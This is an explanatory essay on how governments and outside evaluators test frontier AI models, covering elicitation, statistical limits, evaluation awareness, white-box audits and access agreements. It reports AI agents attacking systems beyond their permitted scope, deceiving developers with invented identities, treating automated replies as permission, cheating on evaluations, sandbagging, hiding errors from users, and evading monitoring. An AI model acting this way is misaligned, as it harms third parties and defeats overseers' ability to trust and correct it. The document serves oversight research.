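The examiners also need the right version of the model. In the commercial product, a refusal may hide an ability, and usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable figure. They therefore ask the developer for a helpful-only version, or for one with its safety classifiers off. The results then show what someone who stole the model or defeated its safeguards could get from it, which is much more than an ordinary customer would get. But safeguards do fail. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique for generating prompts that get past even the best-defended systems.

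Testing with lowered safeguards is risky. In an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, UK AISI found that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that for its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute had switched off the classifiers to measure underlying ability and allowed live internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute had named several systems as off limits but had not explained what the agents could do on the open internet. When it ran Zero Energy later in the year, it gave the agents no internet access, which is safer but makes the test less like a real attack.

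Examiners next try to bring out the most that the model can do, which is called elicitation. They choose the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and each choice can change the score. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes) for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The institute later found that raising such limits also changes how fast the field appears to advance. A failed task therefore shows only that the model failed within a given budget, and a determined criminal might use a larger one.

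Written reasoning helps examiners find out why a model failed. Charnock and colleagues point out that it can help distinguish a lack of ability from a refusal or a deliberately poor performance. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question about a dangerous chemical. If its reasoning contains the right answer followed by a decision to withhold it, the examiner should record that the model was able to answer but refused. Without the reasoning, the wrong answer would look like a lack of ability.

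Even when a task is scored only on whether the model finds the hidden string, the model can find it by breaking the rules of the task. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had seen cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff read the transcripts by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate the scores. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published results, though no one could be certain of that. Scoring is even harder when no human can grade the work.

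Finally, the examiners compare the score with a threshold. OpenAI said it placed Astra at its Critical level because, besides the browser attack, the model had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The threshold concerns what a model can do, so a few successes were enough. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the investigation and drew the conclusion itself. A government that relies on a company's threshold accepts the company's view of how much danger is acceptable. If the government has no threshold, officials and developers can argue after the test about whether three successes in ten are alarming.

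### A week to do it in

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The 30 days in the American executive order is about the same length of time. But Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

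Evaluators given three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tools and public tests. They can find obvious weaknesses but lack the time to design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. Long autonomous tasks make the shortage of time worse. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a team could complete only two such runs in a row in five days. It could start dozens in parallel, but a mistake in the set-up would affect every run, and the team might not notice until the week was nearly over.

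Longer testing periods also have drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to the evaluators and may have to delay a release. It may also keep changing the model during testing, so that the evaluators are no longer testing the version it sells.

### UK AISI's results in 2026

The British institute has published the most detailed series of government results. The table gives the main ones by date of publication.

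| 2026 | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 successes in 10 attempts |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | No success |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 successes in 10 attempts |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 successes in 10 attempts |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 successes in 10 attempts |
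| September | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Attacks outside permitted scope | 29.2% of runs |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks outside permitted scope | 6.3% of runs |
| September | GPT-5.5 | Attacks outside permitted scope | None |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 successes in 12 attempts |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 successes in 11 completed attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No success |

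Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the range had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts a month later. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. The three successes on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial plant's systems, are stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

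Zero Energy was a much harder test. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security. The models received an objective and a connection but no passwords. Both versions of Astra formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

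Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a well-run company:

- UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network or responded.
- One group of Windows protections was off because it worked badly inside the simulation.
- An error in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that should have been out of reach at the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise".

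The last of these matters most for the stated risk. The test shows that Astra can find its own way through a hardened network that nobody is guarding, but it doesn't show how often Astra would have got in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

The September test measured a tendency, meaning what a model does when it has a choice. UK AISI gave models a security exercise in a simulated environment and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack on systems outside the exercise. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

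Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and that Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An examiner without access to that reasoning might have attributed the attack to a misunderstanding.

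OpenAI's own testing ranked the two models the other way round. According to its system card, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. In UK AISI's test, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results may well be correct, because an exercise in breaking into systems gives a model a strong reason to attack, and routine coding work gives it little. A buyer who wants help with ordinary programming could reasonably prefer OpenAI's figure, but an official worried about autonomous hacking should give more weight to the institute's. Neither figure is the model's general failure rate, because a failure rate exists only for a particular set of tasks.

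### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose examiners run a model many times and see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the *n* trials are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

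The 3 is a rounding of 2.996, the natural logarithm of 0.05 with its sign reversed.

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A model that failed more often than that would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing every trial. If people use the model a million times a day, a 0.1% rate would mean about 1,000 failures daily, though the true number may be zero. Even if OpenAI's 54,000 simulated tasks had produced no flags, the bound would have allowed about 56 failures a day at that volume.

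Examiners would need about three million trials without a failure to bound the failure rate at one in a million. That is feasible for short questions but not for long autonomous tasks, because three million runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy would cost about $500 million. UK AISI has released a tool that directs computing time to estimates that are still uncertain and stops testing where they are precise. This makes testing cheaper, but measuring very rare failures still requires a very large sample.

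The formula also depends on assumptions that rarely hold:

- Independence. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, they reveal little about a thirty-first scenario. Treating the 30 scenarios as the real sample raises the bound to about 10%.
- Complete scoring. If the scorer notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles.
- Similarity to real use. The trials must resemble what users will ask, in roughly the same proportions. Users bring tasks that no examiner imagined, and attackers search deliberately for the rare inputs that make a model fail. A backdoor that opens only on one odd phrase could survive three million ordinary questions.
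- Unchanged behaviour. The model must act in the trials as it would in use.

If a test set differs from real use, running more trials won't make the results more representative. Developers can partly correct for this by basing tests on records of actual use, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks, and examiners can add scenarios from past incidents. UK AISI found such incidents valuable in assessing Astra. It also warned that a full assessment requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown, which it called an open technical question.

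### When the model recognises the test

The last assumption fails if a model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in the two.

Test environments contain many clues about who is running the test. In April 2026 UK AISI described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated part of its research platform. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This shows that an agent can recognise who is testing it, but not that it will behave better as a result.

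OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied whether OpenAI's model o3 behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. They edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed remarks about a possible test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results are good evidence that a belief about testing affects what o3 does, and doesn't just accompany some other difference between the runs.

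Later models may recognise tests without putting this into words. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs of unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Anthropic also used a technique that turns internal activity into readable text, and found such signs 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned them. These methods infer what a model represents internally and may be wrong in individual cases. Apollo, which published the figures together in May 2026, is in the business of evaluating models and wants wider access for evaluators, but the Mythos figures come from Anthropic, which had no obvious motive to exaggerate a weakness in its own tests.

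The more trials a model recognises as tests, the weaker a clean result becomes. If it recognised a random 6.5% of 3,000 trials and behaved perfectly in those, the examiners would still have about 2,800 informative trials, and the bound would hardly move. If it recognised 90%, only 300 would be informative and the bound would rise to 1%. But recognition is unlikely to be random. A staged temptation to cheat probably looks more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet does, so a model may recognise exactly the trials that matter most. Examiners also can't discard the affected trials if the model doesn't reveal which ones it recognised.

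The error could also go in either direction. A model may behave better in a test to appear safe, or deliberately perform badly on a dangerous task. A model that recognises a simulation might instead attack more freely because nobody can be harmed. UK AISI names this problem as the main limitation of its September results, so Astra's 29.2% could overestimate or underestimate how often it would attack live systems in the same situation. The institute still considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face supports that judgement.

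Reading a model's written reasoning is no longer enough to audit its alignment. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI calls for methods that go further.

### Showing an ability and ruling one out

Outside testing can give strong evidence that a model has an ability, even from a few runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts at Zero Energy, which puts its true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The model's awareness of being tested could hardly have produced a false success, because it had to actually take control of a network. Cheating or an error in the set-up could inflate such a result, so the transcripts are needed to check for both. UK AISI regards its results as showing the models' minimum abilities, and expects that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve on them.

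Such a finding can be useful despite its caveats. The NCSC said the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but judged it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. It advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

Claims that a model lacks an ability are much weaker than claims that it has one. In April UK AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because its test ranges contained none. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* misreported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The Cooling Tower range shows how easily this mistake arises. Mythos Preview's first version failed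 there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so the result showed almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later a newer version completed the range.

Claims that a model lacks a harmful tendency are even weaker. They have the same problems of budget and coverage, and they are also the most vulnerable to evaluation awareness, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in the September test, which is decent evidence that it was less inclined to them than Astra under those conditions, but only weak evidence that it would never attempt one.

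A developer can still argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous because it failed the tests, and in 2024 UK AISI published a template for this argument about cyber attacks. The argument is credible if the testers had an unrestricted version of the model, a large budget and enough time, and if the model fell far short of the threshold. OpenAI can no longer make this argument for Astra. It must instead show that its safeguards work and that the model stays within its instructions, which are both claims about rare failures.

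## Inspecting a model's internals without taking a copy

A model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them, so an examiner needs evidence other than its answers. Some of that evidence is in the network's weights and activations and in the developer's files. The examiner can use both sources without a copy of the model, because the developer can run the examiner's procedures on its own machines.

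### What deeper access makes possible

Suppose a government team wants to know whether a model has a hidden ability to write malware. With black-box access alone, the team can only vary its questions, which may not reveal the ability. White-box access and outside-the-box information give the team several better methods.

The team can read the model's activations. It records one layer's activations, a list of numbers *h*, both in situations it knows to be tests and in ordinary use, and fits a simple classifier called a probe:

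s = w · h + b

Here *w* is a direction in the space of activations and *b* is a constant. A high score *s* suggests that the model represents its situation as a test. The team can also change the activations while the model runs. If *v* is a direction of length one that stands for "this is a test", replacing *h* with h − (h · v)v removes that component, and the team can check whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, some kinds of misaligned behaviour then became more common.

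Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safeguards. An examiner can fine-tune a model in the same way and then repeat the malware test. If the score jumps after a handful of examples, the model almost certainly had the ability already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the best methods of making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

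Searching the training data can show where a problem came from. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. The malware team might look for collections of attack code or for documents that someone planted to create a backdoor.

Finally, the team can compare checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly followed the preferences of whatever graded them over their users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on. An examiner who receives only the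 finished model can't see how its behaviour changed during training.

### The argument for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access could help auditors rule out failures, which black-box tests alone can't do. If auditors understood the computation inside a model, they could predict how it would handle whole classes of input. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than many even-handed replies. But a classifier may fail because it is a poor one, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

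They also argue that white-box attacks are stronger. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to break an openly available model, then trying the same text on the closed ones. Since outsiders already attack closed models this way, it would be odd to give an official examiner weaker tools. Examiners with full access can also alter the activations directly, which may expose a backdoor that no known question would trigger. But a failure that appears only under altered activations might never occur in use, so an examiner still has to look for an input that produces it.

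*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing by arguing that it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks, and gives results guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The last argument was fair in 2024, but it is much weaker for models that can tell a test from real use.

The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and recognises three standards of what is appropriate, without describing the access that each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to match:

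| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative processes |

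This matching is the paper's own interpretation, and the standards are expected to change. Under the paper's guidance, GPT-6 Astra, which has a Critical rating in cyber operations, would call for AL3.

Apollo Research wants the middle standard raised now. It would treat access to fine-tuning, activations and unedited written reasoning as part of the state of the art for tests of whether humans could lose control of a model. It also proposes parity, under which outside evaluators get whatever kinds of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Parity would keep up with technology without new rules, but it would give outside evaluators little access if the developer had done little testing itself.

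### Does deeper access find more?

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested this with a contest, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). They trained a model to have a secret aim, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are the automatic graders used in training, and they make mistakes. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing such mistakes, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. One supposed mistake was scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited mistakes that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

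Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it:

| Teams | Weights | Training data | Found the hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams | Yes | Yes | Yes, all three |
| One team | No, queries only | No | No |

The successful teams used adversarial prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, among other methods. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many separate features that a person can try to label. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams is a very small sample. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the contest can't show which mattered more. The training data also contained documents that nearly described the planted aim, and an accidental flaw may leave no such evidence.

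*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest run by UK AISI and its collaborators. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Black-box methods failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Methods that used the models' internals were more promising but also unreliable. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models to full strength every time, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement alone does not prove that a model was underperforming deliberately. This matters less to a government that wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score shows this whether or not the earlier underperformance was deliberate.

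*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, is the most difficult evidence for advocates of white-box access. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with black-box tools that generated many varied prompts. Tools for reading the internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own added little once the agent had to decide when to use them and how to interpret their output. Human specialists might have made better use of them. Models trained on invented documents were also easier to detect than models trained on examples of the behaviour, which is another reason to be cautious about the Anthropic contest.

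False alarms are a larger problem when an examiner is looking for something rare. A probe might flag 95% of deceptive answers and only 1% of honest ones. If 100 answers in a million are deceptive, the probe catches 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Such a probe is useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read, but a regulator couldn't fine anyone based on its flags alone.

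Even complete access to a model does not guarantee that inspectors can find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection will find, even with all the weights.

In all three contests, researchers built the flaws themselves. Evaluators obtained one of the more useful results at a working developer by reading code and documents and talking to staff. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined how OpenAI monitors its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities,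 including one that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. Questioning the model would not have revealed this flaw, because it was in the system around the model. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Ways to let an examiner in

In the usual arrangements the weights stay with the developer. The arrangements differ in what else could leak, what they cost and what the examiner still can't see:

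| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What could leak | Main cost | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners working on the premises for weeks or months | The developer | Know-how that examiners remember | Examiners' time, and staff to host them | Whatever the agreed scope leaves out |
| A secure room for visits | The developer | Notes and memories, though less of the company's daily work | Travel, a guarded room, supervision | Files that nobody brings to the room, and everyday practice |
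| An interface that runs the examiner's code | The developer | Outputs from which someone could rebuild weights | Engineering work to build the interface | How the company made the model and uses it |
| A hardware enclave | The developer, in encrypted form while the test runs | Secrets exposed by a flaw in the hardware, or by the outputs | Slow, cumbersome computation | Everything outside the enclave |

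A secure room is the simplest way to give an examiner unrestricted use of a model. Casper and colleagues compare it with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. An inspector can look at anything in the room but takes away only a report. But much of the relevant evidence about a model is in chat channels, monitoring dashboards and what engineers know, which an inspector who stays in the room will miss.

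An examiner can work remotely through an interface. The developer can supply a mock version of the model, which the examiner uses to write and debug a test before sending it to run on the real model.

Deciding which outputs are safe to return is difficult because activations can reveal a model's weights. A layer of a network multiplies its input activations *h* by a matrix of weights *W* to give z = Wh. If the layer has *n* inputs, an examiner who collects *n* independent pairs of *h* and *z* can solve for *W* exactly without downloading it. A small sample of the weights themselves would be of little use to a thief. A blanket ban on sharing weights would therefore block such samples but still let an examiner reconstruct whole layers from activations. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which a developer can object to a specific request and someone else decides.

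Examiners also have material to keep secret, especially their test questions. A hardware enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it. In principle, it can hold both the model and the questions and release only the result, so that neither side sees the other's material. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient on large computations before evaluators can rely on them at scale. One current form of these tools also requires all parties to be online at the same time.

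Google has tried this kind of protection in a pilot with AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage. Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google DeepMind staff expect the guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies. For example, an intelligence agency could test whether a model contains information about a flaw in a weapons system without telling the developer that the flaw exists. But enclaves can't replace interviews or a search of the company's records, so they suit specific tests better than open-ended investigations. The examiner also needs proof that the enclave holds the model customers use.

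### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports such access, arguing that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the model was finished, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

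OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code and training data. The terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | What it will assess | What it may see | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, related code and data, training records, monitoring systems | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods |
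| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Other training runs are outside the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, for monitoring and debugging | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

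Apollo's task is the most ambitious. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: training did not reward subversion, strong tests don't elicit it, the model has never attempted it in internal use, and the developer would detect subversive reasoning. The third claim can't be checked without the company's logs. Checking the first requires the training data and the rewards the model received, and OpenAI has agreed to provide both where relevant.

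OpenAI chose the evaluators. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), it also in many cases approves the individual members of their teams, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions listed in the article largely match Apollo's own account. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

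METR has the clearest financial position. It is funded by donations and takes no pay for evaluations, but accepts access and computing credits from the companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. OpenAI is to provide Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing power for their tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. These ties don't prove bias, but an evaluator that can't do its work without a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it, even if it receives no fee. Illinois will impose a stricter requirement from January 2028, when developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits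 and publish summaries, though the developer will still be the auditor's client.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can then explain how the removals weaken those conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary, but could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

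The agreements still fall short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators get no access to Slack, where much of a company's daily discussion happens, and thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. Balesni has a grievance, but OpenAI itself concedes that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

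Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what both companies promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It also set the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings.

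An earlier METR project at Anthropic shows how redactions can limit what an outside reviewer reports. After about 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic redacted so much that METR could not give its more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would show others how to go faster. A regulator could still read the full version in confidence.

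No government is a party to the four agreements, and what Apollo or METR learns at OpenAI doesn't automatically reach one.

### Hungary's proposal for EU teams

In October 2026 Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a European Frontier AI Safety Team, which would put public examiners in this position. Its experts would join a developer's work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop a model they judged dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). The paper describes them as vetted in advance and cleared for secret material, according to a Politico report relayed in Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, said on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

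The proposal differs from OpenAI's scheme on almost every point that critics raised. A public body would choose the examiners, the company could not narrow the questions, and a bad result could have consequences beyond a critical report. The proposal would also give officials unusual influence over a private company's research. The auditing contests suggest that a team with the power to halt a training run would sometimes misread the evidence. It would probably be sensible for examiners to report dangers and for another official to decide whether to order a halt, with the company able to challenge that decision.

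Location is a more immediate obstacle. The leading developers do most of their training in the United States, where an EU team has no right to enter a building. Article 92 of the AI Act can cover the weights of a model on the European market, but it doesn't entitle EU staff to work permanently in a Californian office. The EU could offer developers an incentive to host them, such as fewer separate requests for information. If the US government objected, even a willing developer might have to refuse.

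Embedded examiners would have to ask about judgements as well as facts. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's system card for Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, but another developer might score the same refusal as a failure. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which such choices arise, so that developers have to explain each one. Without such a list, even an examiner with complete access to the weights might never think to ask about these choices.

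### How much weight the security objection deserves

Developers object that every examiner is another way for secrets to get out. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to sort the danger into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from what an examiner sees
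- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work ends

These dangers need different remedies. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines removes most of the risk of theft. Accounts that expire automatically prevent examiners from keeping access after the job ends, and separate copies for fine-tuning prevent them from damaging the original. Charnock and colleagues add background checks, escorts, document rooms, and records of every file that an examiner opens. The summer pilot at OpenAI used several of these measures. Both researchers had escorts and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and they still found serious faults.

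Know-how is harder to contain, because an examiner can't forget one company's methods before visiting the next. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly recruit each other's researchers. They point to financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses and legal rules on conflicts of interest let auditors examine the accounts of competing firms. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, since a stolen training method could be worth far more than most of what an auditor learns from a firm's accounts. Banning examiners from working for a rival developer for a year or two after an inspection would help, but it would also make them harder to recruit.

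The study by Hurel and colleagues, which Google supported, doesn't cover access by government regulators, which would pose different risks. A government team might hold the secrets of every major developer at once, making it an attractive target for foreign spies. But it would also have security clearances, secure buildings and criminal penalties for leaks, which few private evaluators can match. Developers have already accepted classified testing by CAISI, so they evidently don't consider the risk from officials too great.

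Security is a strong reason to limit what leaves the company's premises. It is a much weaker reason for some other terms in OpenAI's agreements, such as letting the company choose which employees an evaluator may interview. An engineer who talks to a vetted examiner in the company's office, under a confidentiality agreement, adds little to the risk of theft and may be the only person who knows which monitor was switched off.

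## Confirming that the inspected model is the one in use

An examiner can test a model thoroughly and still not know which version is in use. The developer may have switched to a newer version, as Anthropic had when ENISA received Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1. The developer may also serve a compressed copy because it is cheaper, or send some requests to another model when its servers are busy. Its own staff may be using a version that no examiner has seen. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other money-saving changes that customers can rarely detect from the answers alone, such as skipping layers of the network, dropping earlier parts of a conversation or reusing an old answer to a similar question.

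Most of these changes are innocent or made to save money, but some could be meant to deceive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes "fairwashing", in which a provider gives its users a biased model and gives auditors an unbiased one. A developer could likewise give users a dangerous model and auditors a safe one.

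### Volkswagen's diesel cars

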